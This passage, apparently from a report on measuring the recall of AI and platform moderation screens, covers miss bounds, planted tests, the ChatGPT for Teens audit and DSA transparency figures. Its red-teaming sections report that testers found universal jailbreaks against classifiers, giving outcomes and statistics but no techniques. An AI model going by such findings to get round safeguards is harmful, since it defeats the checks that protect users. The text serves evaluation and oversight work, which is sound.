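A company can learn something from misses that come to its attention even if it has no idea how many others there are. Suppose the 10 million conversations were posts on a social platform. The screen removes 800 dangerous posts, and users report others that it had left up. If reviewers confirm 150 of those reports, there were at least 950 dangerous posts, and the screen caught at most 800 of the 950, or 84%. In general:

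recall ≤ T ÷ (T + C)

T is the number of correct removals and C is the number of confirmed misses. The true recall in this example is 80%, so the 84% limit is fairly close. If users had reported only 50 of the 200 misses, the limit would be 94%, which is less useful but still correct.

Users report only the misses they see and are bothered by, which aren't a representative sample, so their reports can't reliably estimate the total number of misses. The reports can still set an upper limit on recall, because any unreported miss makes the true recall lower.

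Agarwal and colleagues give a hypothetical example with a million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses. Even if every removal was correct, recall was at most 1,000,000 ÷ 1,140,000, or 87.7%. If the platform had promised to catch 95% of violations, its own records would show that it had failed, and no random sample would be needed. The paper is purely theoretical, so nobody has yet shown how tight this limit would be on a real platform.

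For a target of 95%, the rule of thumb is that confirmed misses must not exceed about 5.3% of removals. In the running example, 43 confirmed misses would be enough to show that the company had fallen short. The company wouldn't have to wait for all the reports, because later reports can only lower the limit.

The proactive rate, the share of removals that a platform made before users complained, can set an upper limit on the recall of the platform's own detection. For the scam ads that Meta removed in 2025, the rate was 92%. If Meta's systems would otherwise have left up the ads that users reported, those systems caught at most 92% of scam ads. Actual recall can be far below this limit, as it was for hate speech on Facebook.

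### When the limit is wrong

The limit is only valid if T includes every correct removal of the relevant content. Suppose a classifier removes 800 dangerous posts, a separate team removes another 400 by closing accounts, and reviewers confirm 100 misses. The company's recall is at most 1,200 ÷ 1,300, or 92%. If an analyst overlooked the 400 posts removed by closing accounts, the limit would be 800 ÷ 900, or 89%, and the company would seem to have missed a 90% target that it may have met. Agarwal and colleagues consider this the method's main weakness, because large platforms usually remove content in several ways.

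An audit can introduce a similar error. Suppose a platform removes 100 posts, all of them correctly, and misses five. Its recall is 100 ÷ 105, or 95.2%. If an audit estimates that only 95% of the removals were correct, using 95 for T gives a limit of 95 ÷ 100, or 95%, which is below the true recall. The calculation should therefore use the highest plausible number of correct removals instead of the best estimate.

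Each confirmed miss also has to be a real one. If the platform removes a post because it has changed its rules or received new evidence, the original decision to leave the post up may have been right. Ten reports about the same post count as one miss if they concern the same harm. When some cases are doubtful, the company can reduce C by the share that might not be real misses:

recall ≤ T ÷ (T + (1 − doubtful share) × C)

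If 20% of the 150 reported posts were doubtful, the limit in the running example would rise from 84% to 87%. In the example with a million removals, more than about 62% of the 140,000 cases would have to be wrong for 95% recall to be possible. Publishing this break-even share would let readers judge whether the conclusion is reliable.

The removals and the misses also have to come from the same period and the same kind of content. If a company re-scans last spring's traffic and finds 150 old misses, those misses lower the upper limit on last spring's recall. Adding them to this month's hits would make the current screen look better than it is.

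The ratio of confirmed misses to removals can also rise even if the screen works as well as before. If a platform moves some removals to another team, or narrows what it counts as a violation, the number of removals (T) may fall. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing T next to the ratio, so that readers can see when T has changed.

A company can also raise the limit without catching more posts. If it hid the report button and confirmed misses fell from 150 to 15, the limit would rise from 84% to 98%, even though the screen still missed at least 200 posts. Agarwal and colleagues therefore insist that a check that finds no problem doesn't show that moderation is good. They would describe content with few reports as "unexamined" rather than clean.

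### What appeals add

Successful appeals similarly give a minimum for wrongful removals. If a platform reverses 47,000 of a million removals on the original evidence and under the same rules, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, so precision was at most 95.3%. If the platform had promised an error rate of no more than 3%, it broke that promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes or goodwill gestures.

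Anthropic reported that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans. If the reversed bans were from the same period, at least about 0.4% of the bans were wrong. The real share could be much higher, because many wrongly banned users may never have appealed.

Appeals can also lower the limit on recall slightly, by reducing the number of removals that could have been correct. In the example with 140,000 confirmed misses, subtracting the 47,000 reversed removals lowers the limit from 87.7% to 87.2%.

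Agarwal and colleagues show that a contradiction between appeal reversals and an audit is evidence of a problem with the audit or the records, and doesn't by itself show that moderation has got worse. For example, an audit might indicate that at least 98% of a million removals were correct, so at most 20,000 were wrong, when the platform has reversed 47,000. If precision fell to 90% and the audit measured it correctly, the audit would allow for about 100,000 wrongful removals. Genuine reversals can't exceed the actual number of wrongful removals, so the comparison would show no contradiction even though moderation had become much less accurate.

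### Few witnesses in private chats

Limits based on user reports work best where many people see the same content, which is rarely true of chatbot conversations. Even the victims of malware that a chatbot helped write might contact the police without learning that the attacker used AI. An AI company could therefore have very few confirmed misses and a limit close to 100%, even if its screen was poor.

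Outside tips, such as the one about the contractors' API key, are one remaining source of confirmed misses. A second screen is a more regular source, because it can flag conversations that the first screen didn't, and any that reviewers confirm as dangerous are misses. In the capture-recapture example with an overlap of 560, screen A found 800 dangerous conversations and screen B found 140 that A had missed, so A's recall was at most 800 ÷ 940, or 85%. With an overlap of 680, B found only 20 that A had missed, so the limit was 800 ÷ 820, or 98%.

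Screen A's true recall was 80% in both cases, so both limits are correct, although the second is nearly useless. Relative recall would have given 80% in the first case and 97% in the second, and the company couldn't have told from the overlap which figure to believe.

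## Tests with planted dangerous content

A company can also measure recall by sending dangerous conversations of its own through the screen. In a *planted test*, the testers know how many dangerous items went in, so they only have to count how many the screen caught:

estimated recall = planted items caught ÷ planted items sent

If testers send 100 dangerous requests and the screen flags 80, its estimated recall is 80%. Because testers know which requests are dangerous, they don't need a second screen as a substitute for the truth, which Anthropic used when it estimated self-assessment's relative recall. The test also works however rare real dangerous conversations are. In the running example, people would have to label about a million unflagged conversations to find 20 misses, while testers could expect 20 misses from 100 planted requests.

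### How many planted items a test needs

If a screen catches 80 of 100 planted items, the 95% range for its recall is about 71% to 87%. If it catches 800 of 1,000, the range narrows to between 77% and 82%.

By the rule of three, a screen that catches all 100 dangerous items planted in a test could still miss about 3% of dangerous items.

| Planted items, all caught | Recall could be as low as | Possible misses among 1,000 dangerous conversations |
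|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 74% | 260 |
| 30 | 90% | 95 |
| 100 | 97% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 3 |

These limits assume that each planted item is an independent trial. If testers take ten ideas and word each in ten ways, the screen may catch all ten wordings of an idea or miss all ten. The test then has closer to 10 trials than 100, and a perfect score shows only that recall on such ideas is probably at least 74%.

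OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures in tests of a model's own behaviour doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Easy and hard cases

The mix of cases in a test can affect the result far more than the number of cases. Suppose a screen catches 95% of easy cases, such as blatant requests, and 30% of hard ones, such as well-disguised requests. If 10% of the test set is hard, the test gives a recall of 88.5%:

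90% × 95% + 10% × 30% = 88.5%

If 60% of the dangerous conversations in real traffic are hard, the screen's recall there is only 56%:

40% × 95% + 60% × 30% = 56%

A company with 800 hits that relied on the test would estimate about 104 misses, when there were about 629. Adding more test items in the same proportions would make the 88.5% figure more precise but no closer to the true recall. If a company deliberately fills its test set with hard cases, the test will probably err in the other direction and understate recall on ordinary traffic.

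Reporting recall separately for easy and hard cases helps in estimating how much dangerous content there is. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous conversations, 400 easy to detect and 600 hard, and the screen catches 95% of planted easy cases and 30% of planted hard ones. If reviewers sort the 560 hits into 380 easy cases and 180 hard ones, dividing each count by the matching recall gives the correct totals of 400 and 600. This works only if the planted hard cases are as hard to detect as the real ones. If the screen caught just 15% of the real hard cases, there would be 90 hard hits, and the company would estimate 300 hard conversations instead of 600.

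Test results can also go out of date, because people adapt to a screen and its recall falls. Anthropic acknowledges that the effectiveness of its own safeguards may shift as attackers and defenders respond to each other.

### Fixed test sets

In the simplest planted test, a company runs a fixed set of labelled examples through its screen. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built one for a classifier designed to detect attempts to get help with nuclear weapons. They used hundreds of artificial prompts because the agency had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

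The classifier labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Its only errors were misses, and it missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts, so about 73% of the test prompts must have been concerning (3.8% ÷ 5.2%), a far higher share than in real traffic. If there were 400 prompts, only about 108 were harmless, and flagging none of them is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 2.8%. The rate on ordinary conversations is surely much lower, because most have nothing to do with nuclear technology. But when Anthropic ran the classifier on real traffic, it flagged harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless.

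OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives recall figures for the system that monitors conversations with the GPT-5.6 models. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model checks whether they break OpenAI's rules.

| Recall on the test set | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

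The overall figures are higher than the others, presumably because the system can catch a case through either the prompt or the answer. If so, the two checks tend to miss the same cases. If their errors were independent, both checks would miss about 1.3% of the biology cases and 5.1% of the cybersecurity cases. The system missed 5.2% and 19.4%, about four times as many.

Recall on real traffic could be higher or lower than this. OpenAI describes the test as challenging and included borderline cases from real traffic, so the monitor may do better on more typical dangerous requests. For another deliberately difficult test in the same document, OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. But OpenAI had already found the real cases in the test, and the monitor may do worse on those that nobody has found. The company added artificial examples of behaviour it hadn't seen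 in real use, but these cover only dangers that somebody thought of. OpenAI also doesn't say how many cases the test contained, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

The system card reports a separate recall of 93.5% on key prompts from red-teamers who attempted six tasks related to new biological threats. OpenAI calls this an early result and says it is still adding scenarios.

### Red-teaming

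Red-teamers can change their approach after each failure, so their results depend on their skill and on how long they keep trying. The British government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds. It found *universal jailbreaks* for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. These are methods that work across many prohibited requests.

This is compatible with a recall of 80.6% on the fixed test set, because a screen can catch most of the requests in a test set and still fail against an expert who has time to look for a weakness. The institute also had help that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of the rules and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged.

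OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak that the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. In OpenAI's own automated red-teaming, the best universal jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none when retested after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The retest shows that OpenAI stopped that attack, but it doesn't measure how well the safeguards would do against a new one.

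### Refusal rates beside red-team results

Anthropic has published production refusal rates and red-team results for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the newest version flagged 0.05% of queries in a trial on real traffic in December 2025. The 2025 paper that introduced the method reported 0.38%.

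If each conversation in the running example were one query, these rates would produce 5,000 and 38,000 refusals a month. Only 1,000 conversations are dangerous, so at least 4,000 of the 5,000 refusals and 37,000 of the 38,000 would be mistakes. The system with the lower rate would therefore refuse far fewer harmless conversations, but either system could catch all of the dangerous ones or none.

Red-team participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

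| System | Refusals in production | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Older design | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Newest version | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The systems rank differently by refusal rate than by vulnerability rate. The two-stage version refused the fewest queries, while the newest version refused more but had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities. The refusal rate also depends partly on the thresholds Anthropic chooses. For the first three systems, it set them so that the classifiers would refuse about 0.1% of a public collection of chats.

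The red-team figures are uncertain because they rest on so few vulnerabilities. If the newest version were as weak as the older design, 198,000 queries would be expected to reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities, but there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The results also depend on who does the testing. No participant in the bounty programme for the two-stage version found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

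The last column is not an escape rate either. Red-teamers may need thousands of failed queries to find one method that works, but they can then reuse it. The screen's recall may be close to zero against someone who has such a method.

### Covert tests and where they start

Airport security has long used planted tests. Undercover testers carry imitation weapons through checkpoints, and software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags to check whether the screener notices. Inserted pictures test only the screener, while undercover tests also show whether the bag reaches the machine and whether anyone searches it afterwards. Inserted pictures may also make screeners more alert, since people miss more targets when targets are rare.

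An AI company faces the same choice about where to plant its tests. Take the company from earlier whose monitor examines 90% of dangerous conversations and whose classifier flags half of those. Its reviewers open a quarter of the flags and recognise 90% of the dangerous conversations they read. If the company planted 1,000 dangerous conversations, the number caught would depend on where it put them:

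| Where the company plants them | Caught out of 1,000 |
|---|---:|
| Among the flags that reviewers open | 900 |
| In the review queue | 225 |
| In the traffic that the classifier examines | 113 |
| Through ordinary user accounts | 101 |

All four results are correct, but only the last describes what happens to a real user's dangerous conversation. A company that published the first as its "detection rate" would make the process look much more effective than it is.

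Anthropic accidentally ran a small covert test of its nuclear classifier. Some of its red-teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged them. This is useful evidence that the classifier works outside the artificial test set, but Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the red-teamers sent or how many the classifier missed. At the time, the classifier monitored only part of Claude's traffic.

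The company also has to keep planted items out of its hit count. In the running example, if it planted 1,000 conversations and the screen caught 800 of them, its hits would double from 800 to 1,600. It can subtract its own tests, but usually not outsiders' tests, because it doesn't know which accounts are theirs.

### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, published a test of ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI had launched these protections for users aged 13 to 17 in August. The institute's testers posed as teenagers and sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*.

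The tests included 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, so the institute could count how often ChatGPT failed to offer one.

| What the response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---:|---:|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
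| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in 74% of the 201 cases and failed to in about 52. The 95% range for that rate is about 68% to 80%, so chance can't explain so many misses. But the drop from 77% before the launch is only about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is stronger evidence of a change, but the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not be the cause.

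The results also varied widely by topic. After the launch, ChatGPT named a hotline in 77% of the responses about suicide and self-harm, 3% of those about depression and none of those about eating disorders. The overall 23% therefore depends heavily on how many prompts the institute wrote about each topic. ChatGPT also offered unneeded crisis resources in 27 of 30 responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

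OpenAI responded that its data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*. This doesn't contradict the institute's result, because the number of hotline referrals can rise while the share of crisis messages that receive one falls. To use invented numbers, if ChatGPT displayed a referral for 33% of 100,000 crisis messages, it would display 33,000. If the number of messages rose to 160,000 and the rate fell to 23%, it would display 36,800.

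### The dispute over parental alerts

The institute also tested whether ChatGPT would alert parents. OpenAI's staff review flagged content first and aim to notify a parent within an hour, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. The testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Posing as teenagers, they held conversations of up to an hour in which they explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert.

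None of the 13 accounts triggered an alert, but the true alert rate in such cases could still be as high as about 21%. The testers also used only four invented teenagers. If the system treated all conversations with the same character alike, the test amounted to four trials, and the rate could be as high as 53%. So parents can't count on an alert, though alerts may still work on some new accounts.

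OpenAI objected that alerts work only after parent and teen accounts have been linked for about three hours, and that most of the testing may have finished before then. It told the institute this while reviewing a draft of the report, and later added the delay to a help page. The institute replied that it had linked some accounts for less than three hours and others for longer, and that none produced a timely alert, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Before testing, the institute had also confirmed with OpenAI that the teen features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*.

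OpenAI's objection is strong for the accounts linked for less than three hours. Their alerts weren't yet active, so those tests don't measure how well the system recognises a crisis. But they do show that if a real teenager disclosed a crisis an hour after a parent linked the accounts, the delay would prevent the parent from getting an alert.

The objection fails for the other accounts, but the institute doesn't say how many there were. If there were five, the true alert rate could be as high as 45%. The dates also matter because two of the four characters had eating disorders, and OpenAI didn't introduce alerts for those until September 10.

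The institute suspects that alerts depend on an account's history. In its wider testing, which lasted for weeks, it received four alerts. Two went to the parent of an account that had sent 541 prompts calling for a crisis resource, and they arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two concerned a later account with 251 such prompts, and each arrived within an hour of testing on its topic. (Dividing two alerts by 541 prompts wouldn't give the system's recall, because one alert may cover a whole series of messages.)

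History is a plausible explanation, but the older accounts had also been linked for longer, so the pattern also fits OpenAI's explanation. The new accounts were also free, while the later of the two older accounts was paid. The institute could distinguish between these explanations by linking a new set of accounts, waiting a day and repeating the same conversations.

### Why a planted test can't count the misses

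Testers choose how many dangerous items to send, so a planted test can't measure prevalence, the share of real traffic that is dangerous. For example, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers and classified more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders to researchers*. Most teenagers ask ChatGPT about other things, so this result doesn't show what share of its answers to real teenagers is dangerous.

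A company needs real conversations to estimate how often a model gives bad answers in real use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model rewrite the last answer in each. An automatic grader then labelled the results. OpenAI forecast that about 0.02% of answers would break its rules on mental health, although it cautions that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. This forecast and the planted-prompt result concern different models and different definitions of harm, but even a single model could give dangerous answers to half of planted prompts and to only 0.02% of real users' prompts.

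In the running example, a planted test that measures 80% recall is consistent with 1,000 dangerous conversations and 200 misses, or with 40,000 dangerous conversations and 8,000 misses. The company needs its hit count to tell these cases apart, because it would have 800 hits in the first and 32,000 in the second.

Even with the hit count, the estimate of misses relies on the assumption that the screen does equally well on planted and real conversations. As with labellers, that assumption fails if the testers overlook the same kinds of dangerous content as the screen.

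## What published figures and disclosure rules let a reader infer

Outsiders can rarely audit a company's traffic, so they depend on what the company publishes. AI developers mostly publish counts of what they caught. European Union rules now require online services to report the recall of their automated moderation, but some of the first figures seem to measure something other than recall.

### What AI developers publish

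The latest half-yearly figures from Anthropic and OpenAI cover January to June 2026. Anthropic also publishes threat reports about misuse its investigators have found. The June 2026 report covers 832 accounts the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026, according to a summary on goargulaainews.web.app (2026).

Other figures give the percentage of sessions in which a classifier triggered an intervention, such as showing a crisis hotline. Still others are estimates of the percentage of users who show a certain risk, such as OpenAI's October 2025 figures on suicidal planning.

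| Figure | Unit | What it bounds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 11.4 million bans, January–June 2026 | Account | Minimum number of accounts that broke some rule, after subtracting wrongful bans | Reasons for the bans, accounts screened, recall |
| OpenAI: 126,597 child-safety reports; Anthropic: 15,079, January–June 2026 | Report | Minimum number of incidents, after subtracting duplicates and false alarms | Uploads screened, precision, recall |
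| Anthropic's threat report: 832 accounts, March 2025–March 2026 | Account | Minimum number of accounts misused in the ways described | How investigators chose the cases, how many they didn't find |
| Share of sessions in which a classifier stepped in | Session | Minimum share of sessions with a real risk, if precision is known | Threshold, precision, recall |
| Share of users who show a risk | User, per week or month | Nothing by itself, because the estimate can be too high or too low | The labeller's error rates, margin of error |

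Anthropic's bans rose more than 16-fold in a year, from 690,000 in the first half of 2025. Part of the increase may come from counting more kinds of ban, because the company described the earlier total only as bans for breaking its usage policy.

Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, a success rate of 3%. The rate rose to 11% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic may have banned more people wrongly or become more willing to reverse its decisions.

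The child-safety figures are more useful because Anthropic divides them by detection method. Matching uploads against known images produced 12,614 reports, and a classifier for new material produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. (These add up to 254 fewer than the total of 15,079.)

A reader could infer from these counts that known images are about six times as common as new ones only if matching and the classifier had the same recall. If matching caught 90% of the known images and the classifier caught 20% of the new ones, there would be about 14,000 cases of known material and 10,000 of new material. New images are harder to detect, so the true ratio is probably well below six to one.

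Anthropic's figure for the second half of 2025 is 5,005 *pieces of content*, while its figure for 2026 is 15,079 *reports*. Because the units differ, dividing one number by the other doesn't give a growth rate.

Percentages in threat reports describe only the accounts that investigators caught. According to goargulaainews.web.app, 67% of the 832 accounts had used AI to write malware, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. That share could have risen because attackers became more dangerous, because investigators spent more time on serious cases, or because low-level offenders learned to avoid detection.

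The share of sessions in which a classifier was triggered is a flag rate. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that scans for signs of suicide or self-harm risk and shows a banner with sources of help. To use invented numbers, suppose the banner appeared in 0.1% of 10 million sessions, and a check of a sample found that 60% of those users were at risk. At least 6,000 sessions would then have involved a real risk, but the number of at-risk users who saw no banner would still be unknown.

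Anthropic has also published test scores on this subject, but they measure how well the model responds, not how much the classifier catches. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk and in 86% of longer test conversations. A user can get a good answer without setting off the classifier, or set it off and still get a bad answer.

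Estimates of how many users are at risk come closest to measuring prevalence, because they aim to count everyone at risk, not just those the company helped or banned. But they depend heavily on the labeller's accuracy. If the labeller marked 0.1% of all users as at risk, but wrongly marked 0.05% of those who weren't, about half of its marks would be false. If it also recognised only a third of the users who were at risk, the true share would be about 0.15%. The two errors partly cancel in this example, but a reader couldn't know that without the error rates.

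### The EU's accuracy and recall duties

Article 15(1)(e) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires providers to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation systems. Under Article 42(2)(c), very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these indicators down by official language.

Implementing Regulation 2024/2835 added a standard template, which applies to data from July 2025 on. The template covers accuracy, precision and recall, and requires each provider to explain how it calculated them. Agarwal and colleagues welcome the required explanation because it should let a reader find out whether a figure came from a random sample, from complaints or from a general impression.

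Neither text specifies which data a provider must use to calculate accuracy. The easiest method is to use the complaints it already records and define accuracy as the share of decisions it didn't reverse. Suppose the company in the running example automatically removes all 8,000 conversations that its screen flags, and 7,200 of them are harmless. If 100 users complain and the company reverses 80 of the removals, its accuracy by this definition is 99%, although only 10% of the removals were correct. If it judged complaints more strictly and reversed only 40, its accuracy would rise to 99.5%. The 200 dangerous conversations that the screen missed would not affect either figure.

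Readers can draw on plenty of user complaints. *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (European Commission, 2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, about 30% of those that users contested.

### Recall in the first standardised reports

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports that eight large platforms made with the new template. The reports cover the second half of 2025. The platforms reported all the percentages except those in the last column, which are calculated from the other three columns.

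| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among the items judged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
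| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube (adverts) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

The last column is a consistency check. Precision and recall together determine how many errors a system makes for each violation:

errors per violation = (1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For X, this gives about 1.55 errors for every 100 violations. X also reports that 1.16% of all its decisions were wrong. Dividing 1.16 by 1.55 shows that about three-quarters of the items X judged must have broken its rules. That share is implausibly high for posts on X as a whole, so X probably measured its recall on content that was already under suspicion, which leaves out most of what a screen could miss.

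This check assumes that a platform's three figures describe the same decisions. Snapchat's figures can't, because a system with its precision and recall would be right at least 89% of the time, even allowing for rounding, and Snapchat reports a lower accuracy than that. The figures may be averages over different categories or countries.

TikTok's "recall" in the table seems to be the share of its removals that were automatic. Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that its automated systems dealt with 93.8% of all violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of their decisions were confirmed as correct. The table gives the same two numbers as recall and precision.

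The template may have encouraged this reading. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it asks for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", but recall also depends on the content that a system did not remove. In the running example, if the classifier removed 750 of the 800 dangerous conversations that the company found and reviewers removed the other 50, the company would report 94% recall under TikTok's apparent method, no matter how many other dangerous conversations it had missed.

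Facebook's 52% looks more like real recall, since violations make up a small share of the items it judged. If the figure is right, Facebook's automated systems missed about 92 violations for every 100 they caught, though reviewers and users may have caught some of the 92. Facebook's accuracy still rounds to 100%, because almost all posts are harmless.

A system that removed nothing would be about as accurate as YouTube's, because only about 1.1% of the items YouTube judged were violations. It is unclear why YouTube's recall is so close to zero, but YouTube may be counting only a narrow class of automatic removals.

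The breakdown by language was also incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. These gaps matter because overall recall can hide the fact that a platform has no working classifier for a particular language, as Facebook's lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers showed.

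Even the hit counts are uncertain. Platforms also have to send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database, and Trujillo and colleagues compared those records with the platforms' own reports. Facebook's two totals for actions it took on its own initiative under its terms differed by about 7%. LinkedIn reported 4 million such actions but sent about 150,000 records, and YouTube reported 30 million, excluding adverts, but sent about 170,000.

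Readers can now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* says, but that volume doesn't reveal how much each platform misses.

### Which AI services the rules reach

The DSA was written mainly for services that host or spread other people's content, and it does not fit chatbots well. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of customised GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of Claude.ai, and the company says the template is "not always suitable" for such a service.

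A reader can't combine these reports with the developers' other figures, because the two cover different services and regions. OpenAI also explains that it may take several actions over one piece of content, and that it lists warnings to users under suspensions of service, so its count of suspensions includes people who never lost access.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first chatbot to be designated this way and had 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives January 2027 as OpenAI's deadline for meeting the stricter obligations.

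It is less clear what this will show about recall. OpenAI already had to report accuracy indicators under Article 15, and the duty to break them down by language is addressed to very large platforms, whereas ChatGPT now counts as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

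### How much companies should disclose

*Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies publish model cards for the classifiers that detect CSAM, grooming and self-harm. A *model card* is a short document that describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Mitchell and others introduced model cards in 2019, and they are now common for AI models in general, but hardly any child-safety classifier has one.

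The missing details affect how platforms use these tools. Some classifiers learn from confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, and these can miss images in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit. A platform that buys a classifier often can't find out which kind it has, though knowing would let it send the images its classifier handles badly to human reviewers. François and colleagues recommend that model cards give separate error rates for photographs and AI-generated images, and for different ages, genders, skin tones and regions.

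They blame the market for the lack of such documents. Fewer than five companies sell classifiers for new abuse material, so a buyer who wants better documentation has few alternatives.

The main argument against disclosure is that it can help offenders evade moderation. ADL's *Platform Transparency Reports* criticises platforms for publishing "numerators without denominators", but accepts that they may withhold details that offenders could use, as well as trade secrets and personal data.

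The strength of this argument depends on how detailed the published figures are. Knowing that a classifier has a recall of 80% doesn't show someone how to get content into the 20% it misses. If they also know that it catches 30% of AI-generated videos and 90% of photographs, they know which to use. A developer could publish the overall figure and give the breakdown to customers and outside auditors in confidence. That would give platforms most of what François and colleagues want for them, although parents and researchers would still have to trust the auditors.

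A company may also leave out its miss rate because it can't measure it. Sampling unflagged conversations raises a privacy problem, and testing on abuse images raises a legal one, because few organisations are legally allowed to hold them.

Cost is a serious objection to publishing detailed breakdowns. A company that breaks recall down by 24 languages and ten kinds of danger would need 240 figures. The running example has only 200 misses a month, so most of the groups would contain one miss or none, and no audit could measure recall for them. Cost is a much weaker objection to publishing a single overall figure, particularly if the company gives it as a range.

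Facebook raised a different objection in 2019, when a group of outside experts asked it to publish precision and recall. It replied that ambiguous cases would complicate these figures, though Davy points out that Facebook was already using such figures internally. Publishing two figures, one that counts borderline cases as violations and one that doesn't, seems a better response to ambiguity than publishing none.

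A company that counts the violations it missed can look worse than one that doesn't. This may be why Facebook's 52% is so much lower than TikTok's 93.8%. If regulators and journalists rank companies by these numbers, companies will have a reason to choose the more flattering definition. Requiring them to explain their method helps only if readers check it.

Agarwal and colleagues would go further and have companies announce targets for precision and recall in advance, so that there is a standard to judge their results against. They concede that companies would be tempted to set easy targets or to redefine the content that a target covers. To discourage easy targets, they would require companies to publish the ones they use internally, but an outsider would struggle to verify that the published and internal targets match.

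### The minimum record

To interpret a hit count, a reader also needs to know at least the traffic volume, the coverage, any changes to thresholds or rules, the review capacity, the audit design, and the estimated recall with its interval. The invented figures below cover two months at the company in the running example.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 10 million conversations | 12 million conversations |
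| Coverage | 100% | 90% |
| Threshold and rules | No change | Higher threshold from 1 April, same rules |
| Review capacity | Reviewers read every flag | Reviewers read every flag |
| Hits | 800 | 600 |
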